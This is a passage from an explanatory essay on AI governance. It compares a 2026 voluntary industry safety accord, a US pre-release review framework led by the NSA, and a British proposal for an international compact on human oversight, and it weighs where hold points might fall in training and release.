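Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should:

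- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- set up an independent committee of the board to oversee the system and receive the reports.

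None of the four layers in this account requires a company to stop training at a set point or after a worrying result. The accord could still help, because a hold needs outside auditors and regular monitoring. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. For now, Trump calls the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

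A separate American framework uses a classified capability assessment to decide which models it covers. Trump signed the underlying executive order on 2 June, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports. According to De Mooy, a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) would get access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The framework therefore combines a capability trigger with a time-limited hold, but the hold applies to release and training can continue.

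Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. While officials were developing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

De Mooy wants the review to end in release unless the government invokes a legal power to prevent it. This protects companies from endless delay, but a slow or understaffed reviewer would let a dangerous model through. The French rule at Flamanville is the opposite, and under it the same reviewer would hold up a safe model.

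Other countries could not adopt the American test, because they cannot see what it measures. The United States and China could each run their own secret tests on the same model, much as inspectors from both countries must approve a run under the MIRI draft. But each could then block the other's companies without giving a reason the other could verify. A compute limit is less accurate, but both governments could check the same records.

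Britain has proposed starting with principles. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These checks could give inspectors their first access to laboratories in several countries. Governments could then negotiate hold points once the inspectors had shown what they could reliably measure.
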